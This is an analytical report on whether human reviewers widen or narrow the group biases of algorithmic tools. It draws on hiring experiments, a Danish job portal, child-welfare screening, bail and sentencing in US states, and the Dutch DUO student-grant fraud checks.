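The reversal with the generic tool is less certain than it appears in the table. The conference paper reports discrimination against women among reviewers who used the tool. In the full report, one analysis finds that the tool only reduced the bias against men, except among male reviewers, where the bias reversed. The tool moved choices towards men in both accounts, but to different extents.

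The results for nationality were less encouraging. Without a tool, reviewers tended to favour applicants from their own country. German reviewers' bias against Italians remained when they used the fair tool, which ignored nationality, because they could still see each applicant's nationality. The generic tool made reviewers less likely to choose Italians.

Reviewers' independence did not make their choices more accurate. Without a tool, they did no better than random selection, and having a tool did not improve their results. They would have earned more by following it. This fits the definition of algorithm aversion, although the tools' advantage is probably overstated because the researchers did not test them on a separate group of applicants. Following the generic tool would have paid better than following the fair one, so the experiment gave reviewers a financial reason to discriminate.

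Reviewers who said they had relied on the tool were no more likely than others to have followed its recommendations, so an assessor should not treat a staff survey about trust in a tool as evidence of how staff use it. Reviewers also rated the two tools as equally fair, even though they had been told which one could discriminate.

### Whether the tool enlarged reviewers' biases

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers overrode the fair tool to favour the kinds of applicants they preferred, and followed the generic tool more often when it favoured the same kinds. The second pattern is selective adherence, but one of their main results gives little support for it.

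Before making any choices, reviewers stated which kinds of applicants they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them. Reviewers who expressed a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often. But these preferences predicted choices about as strongly whether reviewers used the fair tool, the generic tool or no tool.

In a hypothetical example, reviewers who prefer women choose the woman in 60% of mixed pairs without a tool, and reviewers who prefer men choose her in 50%. A tool that favours men might lower both rates by 6 percentage points, to 54% and 44%, leaving the gap between the two groups at 10 points. Under selective adherence, only the reviewers who already preferred men would follow the tool. Their rate would fall to 44% while the other stayed at 60%, widening the gap to 16 points. The JRC's results look more like the first pattern.

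Other results in the full report are mixed. The generic tool, which favoured men, influenced male reviewers more than female ones, as expected under selective adherence. The report contradicts itself on nationality. One passage says the generic tool increased bias against Italians most among Italian reviewers, but a later one says it influenced Germans more.

The evidence that reviewers acted on their stated preferences is also weaker for gender than for nationality. In a separate analysis of reviewers who worked without a tool, stated gender preferences had no detectable effect on their choices.

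Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a theory that a fair tool could help a biased reviewer discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman's work would be worth 7 points and a man's 6, but an employer will hire the woman only if she appears at least 2 points better. With an accurate tool, the employer sees a difference of 1 and hires the man. Without it, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman, so accurate information can reduce her chance of being hired.

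If this had happened in the experiment, preferences would have mattered more among reviewers who had a tool. Preferences did not matter more, but this was a weak test of the theory because reviewers who largely ignored the grades could not have gained much precision from them.

Whether reviewers "added" bias depends on the comparison. If the JRC had applied the fair tool automatically, no reviewer's preference for their own nationality could have affected the outcome, so human review added bias compared with automatic use. An assessor deciding whether to keep human review needs this comparison. To decide whether to introduce a tool, an assessor needs to compare reviewers who have the tool with reviewers who don't. Reviewers without a tool had the same preferences and gave them about the same weight, so the fair tool did not make reviewers more biased.

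The experiment also gave reviewers little chance to improve on the fair tool, which had the same information as reviewers except for applicants' gender and nationality. Reviewers knew nothing else about an applicant's circumstances, such as parental leave, so the experiment could show harm from their discretion but hardly any benefit.

Thirteen of the professionals gave follow-up interviews. They thought they were better than a tool at judging individual circumstances, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. They also tended to put their employer's interests first, and some said they would follow a biased instruction from their company. The report concludes that reviewers go along with discrimination when it serves their organisation's goals. That conclusion depends on what these few volunteers said, because reviewers in the experiment had no employer instructing them.

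### Hiring with racially biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people followed biased advice much more closely. The University of Washington team analysed choices by 528 American volunteers. The jobs covered eight high-status occupations, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and eight low-status ones, such as housekeeper and usher.

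For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the test. Names and memberships of student or cultural groups indicated their race. Other volunteers had earlier rated these four candidates' work histories as similarly good. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded any trial in which a participant chose that person.

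All participants first chose without advice. They then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated these recommendations instead of running a hiring tool. For moderate bias, they used the rates at which three real language models had preferred white candidates, and in some trials they reversed the direction of the preference. The severely biased recommendations included every candidate from one racial group and none from the other.

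| Recommendation | High-status jobs: tool favoured white candidates | High-status jobs: people favoured white candidates | Low-status jobs: tool favoured white candidates | Low-status jobs: people favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
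| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without advice or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. With moderately biased advice, their choices did not differ significantly from the tool's recommendations. They resisted severely biased advice slightly, and their choices were 9 to 15 percentage points less biased than the recommendations. Overall, participants' choices clearly followed the advice, although a few of the differences between moderately biased advice and neutral or no advice were not statistically significant.

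The 90% figure is the share of choices that favoured white candidates, not the share of successful candidates who were white. Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so they always took both candidates from one racial group and one from the other. If 90% of the choices favour white candidates, about 95% of white candidates and 55% of the others get an interview, which gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.58. With moderate bias in favour of white candidates for high-status jobs, the ratio is 0.71. Both ratios are below four-fifths, although the participants had no significant racial preference when they worked alone.

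People who doubted the tool could still be influenced by it. Participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when severely biased advice went against those candidates. Participants who said the advice was unimportant resisted severe bias that matched common stereotypes, but not severe bias that contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias is easier to notice when it follows a familiar stereotype. This came from an exploratory analysis, so it is still a hypothesis.

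### Taking an implicit association test first

Some employers use an implicit association test in training on unconscious bias. The test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories. In this version, the categories combined race with high or low social status. Someone who is faster when "white" shares a key with "high status" than when it shares one with "low status" is taken to associate "white" more strongly with high status.

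Participants were randomly assigned to take the test before or after choosing candidates. Wilson and colleagues report that taking it first could increase participants' selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%. For example, those who took it first tended to favour Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs.

This is weak evidence for using the test as a safeguard. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was significant. None of the significant results showed that the test reduced the influence of biased recommendations. The test may have made participants' choices less stereotypical in general without making participants more resistant to the tool.

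People's test scores did not help predict their choices, so this experiment gives employers no basis for using the scores to decide who should review applications. If taking the test helped at all, it may have been by reminding people about stereotypes, which a simpler prompt might also do.

### One model reduced bias and another increased it

The type of model can also change the result, even when reviewers see the same screen. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed people eight short professional biographies and asked them to pick the four that belonged to a given occupation. The other four came from a similar occupation, such as physician when the task was to find surgeons. Each occupation had equal numbers of men and women.

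Some participants worked alone, while others received recommendations from a neural network, a simpler model based on word counts, or random selection, without knowing which. The measure of bias is the share of qualified women whom participants correctly identified minus the share of qualified men. The table gives this gap in percentage points for three of the six occupations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

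| Occupation | People alone | Neural network alone | People with neural network | Word-count model alone | People with word-count model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +9* | +11* | +3 | +23* | +15* |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7* | −3 | −16* | −16* |
| Teacher | +10* | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 |

Participants showed no significant gender gap in any of the six occupations with the neural network, but they favoured female paralegals and male surgeons with the word-count model. The word-count model also improved accuracy more. For surgeons, people alone found 61% of the right biographies, compared with 68% with the neural network and 74% with the word-count model. An employer that chose the model with the most accurate final decisions would therefore have picked the one that left more gender bias.

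Participants agreed with the word-count model's mistakes 70–81% of the time, compared with 50–66% for the neural network's mistakes. Peng and colleagues suggest that people could more easily understand the simpler model's choices, but they did not test this. Before participants received advice, their choices overlapped with the two models' choices to a similar extent, so prior agreement does not explain the difference.

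The paper's results table shows significant gaps for the neural network in three of the six occupations, although the text describes the network as having no significant bias. The network therefore did not reduce bias simply by being unbiased. Chance may also have affected the results. People who received random recommendations had a significant 13-point gap against female surgeons, although random advice favours neither gender on average. The experiment supports testing each model with its reviewers, but it is weak evidence that neural networks generally make people fairer.

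### Why the results differ

Earlier research had shown that people who use a tool do not simply match its performance. Peng and colleagues cite Green and Chen (2019) among the experiments on how a model's accuracy affects the accuracy of joint decisions. People with a tool can sometimes outperform both the tool and people working alone, but a more accurate tool does not always lead to more accurate decisions. The later experiments suggest bias is equally hard to predict from the tool alone.

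Reviewers' existing preferences probably affect how they respond to biased recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) on selective adherence, which can occur only if reviewers already have a bias. The JRC's reviewers had stated their preferences and saw a table of them before choosing, which may have encouraged them to stick to their own criteria. In the Washington experiment, participants showed no significant racial preference without advice, so they had less reason to resist the tool.

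How closely matched the candidates were may matter even more. The four suitable candidates in the Washington experiment were about equally qualified, and participants had to reject one of them. The recommendation gave them an easy way to break the tie. The JRC's applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave reviewers other grounds for choosing. If this explains the different results, a biased tool would do most harm in close cases, which many organisations send to human review.

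The JRC's reviewers followed the generic tool as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them it could lead to discrimination. But Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed bias in them. A general warning may be less effective than noticing bias in a particular case. No experiment described here compared the two directly, so an employer should not count on a warning label to protect applicants.

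The headline figures also measure different things. The JRC's 55% is the share of pairs in which reviewers chose the applicant with the much better grade. The Washington study's 90% is the share of trials in which participants chose more people from the favoured racial group. The contrast between weak and strong influence is real, but the gap between the two percentages does not measure its size.

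### What the laboratory leaves out

The stakes in these experiments were low. The JRC's human-resources reviewers earned an average of €6.00 for their choices, and its bankers averaged €4.40. Wilson and colleagues paid participants a fixed $8.65, and the candidates were fictional. The experiments therefore cannot show whether fear of blame would make a real loan officer check more carefully or defer to the tool.

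The tools were also simpler than many now in use. The Washington recommendations were simulated, and the JRC trained its models on an adding task and a lending game. Peng and colleagues used real models but ran their experiment in 2019 and showed only the final recommendation. None of these experiments tested a tool that writes a detailed explanation for each applicant, as a language model can. Such an explanation might help reviewers spot a weak argument, or it might make biased advice more convincing.

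Participants had no colleagues to consult or managers to satisfy. They met no applicants, handled no complaints and didn't face the consequences of a bad decision. Each experiment was also a single short session, so it couldn't show how reviewers change over time. Loan officers who use a tool for months may learn where it fails, or may stop checking it after a long run of good recommendations.

The researchers also removed many people who misunderstood the task or paid too little attention. About a third of the professionals who started the JRC survey failed comprehension questions and did not continue. Wilson and colleagues excluded 15% of trials because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate. These exclusions make it easier to isolate the effect of a recommendation, but a real applicant's reviewer may well be distracted or misunderstand the tool.

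## Measuring reviewers' effect in working systems

Records from working systems include evidence of what a short experiment leaves out, such as real applicants, managers, blame and habits formed over years. But organisations rarely assign cases or advice at random, so an assessor has to find a fair comparison in whatever records they kept.

### Comparing recommendations with decisions

An assessor starts with three facts about every case the tool scored: the tool's recommendation, the final decision and the person's group. Let G(tool) be the gap between two groups in the tool's recommendations, G(final) the gap in the final decisions, and G(before) the gap in decisions made before the tool arrived. Then:

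change made by reviewers = G(final) − G(tool)

change since the tool arrived = G(final) − G(before)

As with the laboratory results, the first figure is evidence on whether to keep human review, and the second on whether to keep the tool. The comparison over time is usually weaker evidence, because the law or the mix of applicants may also have changed.

The decisions of "the tool alone" are often hypothetical, because many tools produce only a score or a ranking. The analyst has to choose a cut-off or a number of people to select, and the size of the gap depends on that choice.

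These gaps show how much reviewers changed the decisions. To judge whether the changes were right, an assessor also needs later outcomes, such as repayment or a missed court date, which exist for only some people.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Jobindex is Denmark's largest job portal and also a recruitment agency. For each vacancy, its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people, usually 15 to 25. Since 2023, recruiters have first received a list of 100 candidates from a learned model. They can check the list or skip it, and can search by hand in either case.

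In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed from April 2023 to July 2025. They calculated the ratio of women's selection rate to men's among the CVs in the database. To represent the tool acting alone, they took its highest-ranked candidates for each job, matching the number the recruiter had contacted.

| How candidates were chosen | Jobs | Female-to-male ratio |
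|---|---|---|
| Tool's top picks, without review | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiter contacted people from the tool's list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| Recruiter skipped the list and searched by hand | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiter checked the list, then searched by hand (search only) | 37,070 | 0.876 |
| Combined process (list and later search) | 37,070 | 0.854 |

Women were under-represented in every row, but least so when recruiters both checked the list and searched. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination has a greater effect than the sum of the separate effects.

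The best evidence that review helped comes from the 37,070 jobs in which recruiters checked the list, because the tool and the recruiters can be compared on the same jobs. The tool's top picks for these jobs had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791.

The advantage of the combined process over manual search is less certain, because recruiters decided for each job whether to use the list, often according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the two sets of jobs probably differed from the start. The tool's top picks had a ratio of 0.710 for the checked jobs and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the skipped ones. That difference of about 0.03 existed before any recruiter chose a candidate and could account for most of the 0.041 advantage (0.854 against 0.813). Kaya and Bogers give the advantage as 0.063, but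 they compare 0.876 with 0.813, which leaves out the candidates contacted from the list.

The ratios also compare people in different occupations. Kaya and Bogers call their measure conditional demographic parity, but for these figures the comparison group is every CV that was online that month. If employers advertised more jobs in trades where most candidates are men, the ratio would fall below 1 even if recruiters treated men and women alike within each trade.

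An analysis by job category suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Women were less likely than men to be contacted in about 85% of the 87 categories. The ratio of women's likelihood of contact to men's was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, but 1.39 for executive management. The analysis covers only candidates whom recruiters contacted, so it cannot show whether review improved on the tool within each occupation.

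Jobindex also hides names, photos, birth dates and gender from its recruiters. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for a more diverse shortlist, consciously or not, but that is hard to do without knowing who is a woman. Recruiters may instead have judged relevance better than the model, which Kaya and Bogers think may have learned from data from a time when recruiters still saw names and photos. The results are weak evidence of how reviewers affect decisions in an office where they can see names.

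Kaya works for Jobindex and, unlike Bogers, had access to the data. The company has an interest in showing that its combined process is fair, although the study also found a low ratio for its tool alone. Kaya and Bogers inferred gender from first names where candidates had not stated it, and found the same trends among candidates who had stated it.

The study measures contacts rather than hiring because Jobindex does not know who got the jobs. Jobindex has data on candidates' replies, however, and jobs with a higher female-to-male ratio had a very slightly higher share of positive replies (a correlation of 0.067). There was therefore no sign that more balanced lists were less relevant.

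### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a risk score to help them decide whether to investigate a family when someone reports a concern about a child. As noted earlier, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reported in 2022 that staff narrowed the tool's racial gap from 20 to 9 percentage points.

County officials then told the researchers that the county used different data and exclusions for its own analysis. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats all the calculations, with 35,697 children instead of 51,750. The figures for the tool alone assume that the county would investigate every child whom the tool rated as high risk.

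| | Original analysis | Repeat analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Staff with the tool: Black and white children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Staff before the tool: Black and white children investigated | 52.5% and 41.2% | 50.5% and 42.7% |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

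The main finding held up in the repeat analysis, where the racial gap was 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 points for staff who used it. The gap had been 7.8 points before staff had the tool. Staff prevented the tool from widening the gap, but there is little sign that having the tool narrowed it.

These rates also don't show that staff corrected the tool's mistakes about Black children. Suppose staff had ignored the facts and, for both groups, dropped 37% of the cases the tool would have investigated and added 23% of those it would not. They would have investigated about 50% of Black children and 43% of white children, which matches the actual figures. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which studied the same county, is consistent with staff treating both groups alike when they overrode the tool. It found that staff's willingness to follow the score did not differ by race in a way that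 would compound earlier injustice.

The tool was 4.5 points more accurate than staff in the original analysis but 2 points less accurate in the repeat, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better. They add that an investigation can affect the outcome the tool is meant to predict, and that staff were not trying to predict the same thing.

The repeat analysis also shows that data preparation can change the results. In the original data, the share of children investigated rose by about 10 percentage points after the tool was introduced, but in the new data it barely changed. An assessor should ask who excluded which cases, and whether the findings hold under other reasonable choices. Both analyses used scores that the county had recalculated to correct a technical fault, so staff may have seen different scores from those in the data.

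*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025) tested what could not be tested with the Allegheny records, by comparing decisions by child-protection workers with and without access to a risk score. Access reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. One proposed explanation is that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype, but the experiment did not test this. The result may not hold in other agencies, because the workers studied said they wanted greater equality.

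### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky's judges widened a gap that would have been small if they had followed the recommendations. From June 2011, as described earlier, the state recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to measure the effect. High-risk defendants received no recommendation, so they served as a comparison group:

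effect = change among low- and moderate-risk defendants − change among high-risk defendants

Anything that affected all defendants equally cancels out. This calculation gives the 15-point rise in lenient decisions reported earlier.

Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those with 13 points received the lenient recommendation and those with 14 did not, although their predicted risk was similar. After the reform, being just below the cut-off raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Part of that jump came from the "moderate" label and from differences in criminal records, which had already produced a jump of 6.5 points before the reform. Subtracting this leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation. The recommendation's effect could be as low as 4.6 points, because some judges may not have looked at risk levels before the reform required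 it.

In slides, Albright compared the judges' decisions by race with those of a hypothetical system that followed the recommendations automatically. That system would have given lenient bail to 91.5% of Black defendants and 94.8% of white defendants. The judges gave it to 36.7% and 46.0%. The gap was 3.3 percentage points under the hypothetical system and 9.3 under the judges, and the ratio of Black to white selection rates was 0.97 and 0.80, respectively.

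The earlier override formula implies that reviewers cannot widen a tool's gap between two groups if they reverse its recommendations at the same rates for both. Equal reversal rates could therefore explain the narrower gap in Allegheny County, but not the wider one in Kentucky. Kentucky's judges must have reversed recommendations at different rates for Black and white defendants.

Most of the difference was between judges, so it does not prove that individual judges treated Black defendants worse. The average response to the recommendation was 15 points, but it was 3.8 points smaller among judges whose caseloads had 10 percentage points more Black defendants.

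The main objection is that Albright left this racial analysis out of the main text of the 2025 version. The comparison also omits later outcomes, so it cannot show whether the overrides prevented any crime or missed court dates. The Intercept (2020) reported a 2019 finding that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. That finding is from an earlier Albright paper, so it is not independent confirmation.

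The Intercept also reported that more than half of the reform's initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016. Albright's data end in 2013. An assessor who measures reviewers' behaviour only in the first two years may therefore miss a later return to old habits.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gave judges risk scores to help decide which people convicted of felonies could safely avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac studied what changed when judges began using the scores. People with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones, but total incarceration did not fall. In a 2019 version of the study, they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

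The 2019 version also found that judges followed the score's lenient advice more often for white defendants, according to Stevenson and Doleac's abstract. Selective adherence would produce this pattern. The statewide effect is less clear. Bacon's Rebellion's *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0* reported that the study found no evidence that racial disparities had widened statewide, while The Washington Informer quoted Stevenson and Doleac as saying the tool had failed to reduce them.

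The main objection to calling these overrides biased is that sentencing has several legitimate aims. A judge may depart from the score out of mercy towards the young, or because the offence deserves a harsher punishment than the risk alone suggests. Reoffending is therefore an incomplete test of whether a sentence was right. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges in Kentucky and Virginia differed greatly in how closely they followed the tools, so a statewide average may not reflect what individual judges do.

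### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail decisions are easier to evaluate than sentencing decisions because the judge's legal task is narrower. In the city studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), judges may consider only whether a defendant is likely to miss court or be arrested again. But they see what happens only with defendants they release, just as a bank sees repayment only from people whose loans it approved.

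Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them (15%) fail, meaning that they miss court or are arrested again. A tool that released the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores would release 700 of the same people, 98 of whom failed, and 100 whom the judge kept in jail. If none of those 100 would have failed, the tool's failure rate would be 98 ÷ 800, or about 12%. If all 100 would have failed, it would be 198 ÷ 800, or about 25%. The judge's 15% lies between these rates, so the records cannot show whether the judge's overrides helped.

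The 100 people in jail might not have behaved like released people with the same scores. The judge may have jailed them for a good reason that was not in the tool's data, such as a threat to a witness. An assessor who treats the two groups as alike assumes that the judge knew nothing useful, which is what the assessor is trying to find out.

Random assignment can help. If the court's rota effectively decides who hears each case, strict and lenient judges receive similar defendants, so the lenient judges' cases show what happens to people the strict judges would have jailed. Suppose that, among the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores, judges who release 75% see trouble from 12% of those released, and judges who release 87.5% see trouble from 14%. A straight line through these points reaches 16% at a release rate of 100%, which is an estimate for the tool because it would release the whole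 group. The judge in the example did slightly better, with a rate of 15%.

Angelova and colleagues repeat this calculation for each judge, using a cut-off at which the tool would release the same share of defendants as the judge:

effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − tool's estimated misconduct rate

Comparing the judge and the tool at the same release rate separates skill from leniency. A judge who releases more people than the tool recommends, but ranks them in the same order, would score zero. A positive result means the judge's choices led to more missed court dates or arrests than the tool's would have.

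An analyst can look for bias against a group by making the extrapolation separately for each group. If two groups would get into trouble equally often if released, a difference in average risk cannot explain why judges release one group more. If the groups' average risks differ, the analyst can reweight the cases to compare people who would behave the same way if released.

These methods need many cases and many reviewers. They also fail if reviewers pick their own cases or if a manager gives the difficult ones to experienced staff. An organisation can sometimes collect the missing outcomes instead. For example, a bank could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and see how many repay.

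### Bail judges who override

Angelova and colleagues applied their method to 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool recommended release for most defendants and jail for those with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

On average, the judges' overrides made decisions less accurate. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher than if the tool had released the same share of defendants. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the tool. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, and its abstract gives the same 90% figure.

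Without the extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what the jailed defendants would have done if released. But Angelova and colleagues obtained similar results with several methods of extrapolating, and many judges released nearly everyone in the relevant groups, which kept the extrapolation short.

A more serious objection is that judges may care about things other than misconduct. A judge who releases a parent so that the children are not left alone may be acting humanely, but the method would count a later missed court date as poor judgement. The city's law does not allow such aims, and the results were similar for different types of misconduct and for defendants of different races, ages and education levels. New arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, because they depend partly on where police look.

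The study is mainly about accuracy, and inaccurate overrides are not necessarily biased against a group. Defendants whom judges jailed against the tool's advice were more likely to be non-white than those they released in line with it, but this raw difference does not account for other differences between the cases.

A court also cannot use the figures to decide which of its judges to trust. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges did better than the tool, but the estimates for most individual judges were too imprecise to identify them. A manager who ranked reviewers on similar data would mistake some lucky reviewers for skilled ones.

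### When review appears to help

Of these studies, only the child-protection field experiment deliberately varied reviewers' working conditions, by changing their access to a risk score. Explanations for why review helped in one place and not in another therefore come mostly from comparing settings that differ in many ways.

The best-supported explanation is that review helps when reviewers have relevant facts that the tool lacks and know how to use them. Angelova and colleagues modelled each judge's decisions using only the information available to the tool. The judges who had outperformed the tool also outperformed the models of their own decisions, which suggests they were using other information well. The remaining judges did worse than their models, so the extra information seems to have made their decisions less consistent.

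In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records also showed that the less accurate judges put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. The two groups had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, but the more accurate judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. This difference does not show that a law-enforcement background causes worse decisions.

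Recent events can also distort decisions. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the less accurate judges became more likely to jail unrelated low-risk defendants. This did not detectably reduce misconduct.

Differences between individual reviewers may matter less where everyone works the same way. At Jobindex, only 2.7% of the variation in the gender balance of candidates came from differences between recruiters. Kaya and Bogers suggest the shared search system may be the reason. In Kentucky, by contrast, differences between judges explained most of the racial gap in who benefited from the recommendations.

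The time reviewers spend on each candidate may also matter. When Jobindex recruiters searched by hand, the female-to-male ratio was 0.687 among candidates they saw in search results, 0.693 among those they clicked on and 0.813 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers interpret this as a benefit of closer attention. But the candidates at each successive stage were also better matched to the job, so attention may not be the cause.

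| Condition that may make review helpful | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can see a risk score when the risk is low | Field experiment in child protection, where access to a score reduced racial disparities | Tested, in one setting |
| Reviewers have relevant facts that the tool lacks and use them well | Bail judges who did better than both the tool and a model of their own decisions | Supported by records, but no direct test |
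| Reviewers in different places respond to the tool in similar ways | Uneven responses among Kentucky judges widened the racial gap | Supported by records; the reasons are conjecture |
| Reviewers cannot see names, photos or gender | Jobindex recruiters improved on the tool's list without seeing them | Conjecture; no comparison with recruiters who could |
| Reviewers have enough time for each case | Better gender balance at later stages of selection at Jobindex | Conjecture |
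| Reviewers can look for other candidates, not just accept or reject the tool's | Best gender balance in searches after recruiters had checked the list | Conjecture; recruiters chose when to check it |
| Reviewers and the tool have the same goal | Virginia judges departed from the scores in ways that suggested other aims | Conjecture |

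## Case: fraud checks on Dutch student grants

The Dutch Education Executive Agency (DUO), which pays student grants, checked for fraud with a tool that put one group at a disadvantage, and its caseworkers then made that disadvantage much larger.

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a higher grant, worth about €2,000 more a year according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. Some students claim the higher grant while still living at home. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO looked for them with a risk score, manual selection and home visits.

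The most detailed figures are in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias. It did the work for DUO, using counts from Statistics Netherlands of students of each origin at each stage. The figures count students as having a "non-European migration background" if they or a parent were born outside Europe. Students with this background made up 22% of the 248,650 recipients in 2014, before the government limited new grants to vocational students. Algorithm Audit calls any marked shift in a group's share between stages "bias", whatever the cause, so its findings describe disparities.

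### From risk score to court

The tool was a short list of fixed rules. Students got more points if they were younger or lived closer to their parents. DUO then multiplied the points by a weight for type of education: 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. If two students of the same age lived equally far from their parents and each had 70 points before weighting, the one at the lowest vocational levels would end up with 84 and the one at university with 56. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, by Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, gives a scale on which the first score is "very high" risk and the second is "average".

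According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, officials drew up these rules in 2010 and 2011, starting with a workshop and relying largely on what seemed logical to them. Investigators later found no documents that justified the weights.

The rules did not mention origin, but those on education level and distance from parents favoured students of Dutch origin. In 2014, 63% of recipients at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. The share was 42% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11% among those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age worked in the opposite direction, because students with a non-European background were older on average, but it did not cancel out the other two effects.

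A caseworker then went down a regional list in order of score and chose whom to visit. Reasons for a visit included living with relatives, a long journey to college, many residents for the size of the home and, again, living near one's parents. Caseworkers passed over students who lived alone, with a partner, in student houses or in care institutions. DUO's manual did not explain how to weigh these facts.

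Inspectors, mostly from private companies, visited unannounced. They could ask to look in cupboards or see clothes and toiletries, and could question neighbours if nobody was in. DUO then decided based on their report. It only had to show that the student plausibly did not live at the registered address, not prove that they lived with their parents. It could then reclaim the extra grant and add a fine of up to 50%, or 100% for a repeat offence.

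One student, Mohammed Elazizi, had moved in with his uncle to help care for his grandmother. Inspectors visited four times during the day, when he was often out at an internship or driving a taxi. Three neighbours told them they had never seen "a student" there. DUO reclaimed €1,269.60 and fined him €634.80. On the same facts, a court upheld the repayment because DUO's account was plausible, but overturned the fine because a punishment required stronger proof.

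Students had six weeks to object to DUO itself. If that failed, they could go to a district court and then to the Central Council of Appeal, the highest court for such cases.

### Separating the score from manual selection

Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reported that students with a non-European background were twice as likely as those of Dutch origin to be labelled high risk. It also reported that DUO manually selected them for visits 6.2 times as often, and 1.8 times as often within the low-risk group. The counts for 2014 show that the 6.2 figure is not the effect of manual selection alone.

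| Stage, 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |
| Objected to DUO (whole calendar year) | 1,290 | 85.2% |

Comparing students with a non-European background to all other recipients gives:

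(63.2 ÷ 22.0) ÷ (36.8 ÷ 78.0) = 6.1

The published 6.2 is slightly higher because it leaves out students with a European migration background. Both figures are calculated from all grant recipients, so they combine the effects of the score and manual selection.

The caseworkers' share of the disparity can be estimated by calculating what would have happened if they had ignored origin within each risk group. They selected 5.6% of high-risk students and 0.4% of both the low-risk and the "unknown" groups. Applying these rates to everyone gives a ratio of about 1.7. The actual ratio was 6.1, so manual selection more than tripled the disparity that the score alone would have caused. Dividing 6.2 by 2.0 does not isolate the caseworkers' share, because 2.0 describes the chance of a high-risk label, not of a visit.

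(Algorithm Audit's risk groups add up to 3,180 selected students instead of 2,810. The difference may be visits that could not take place. The ratio is 6.1 with either total.)

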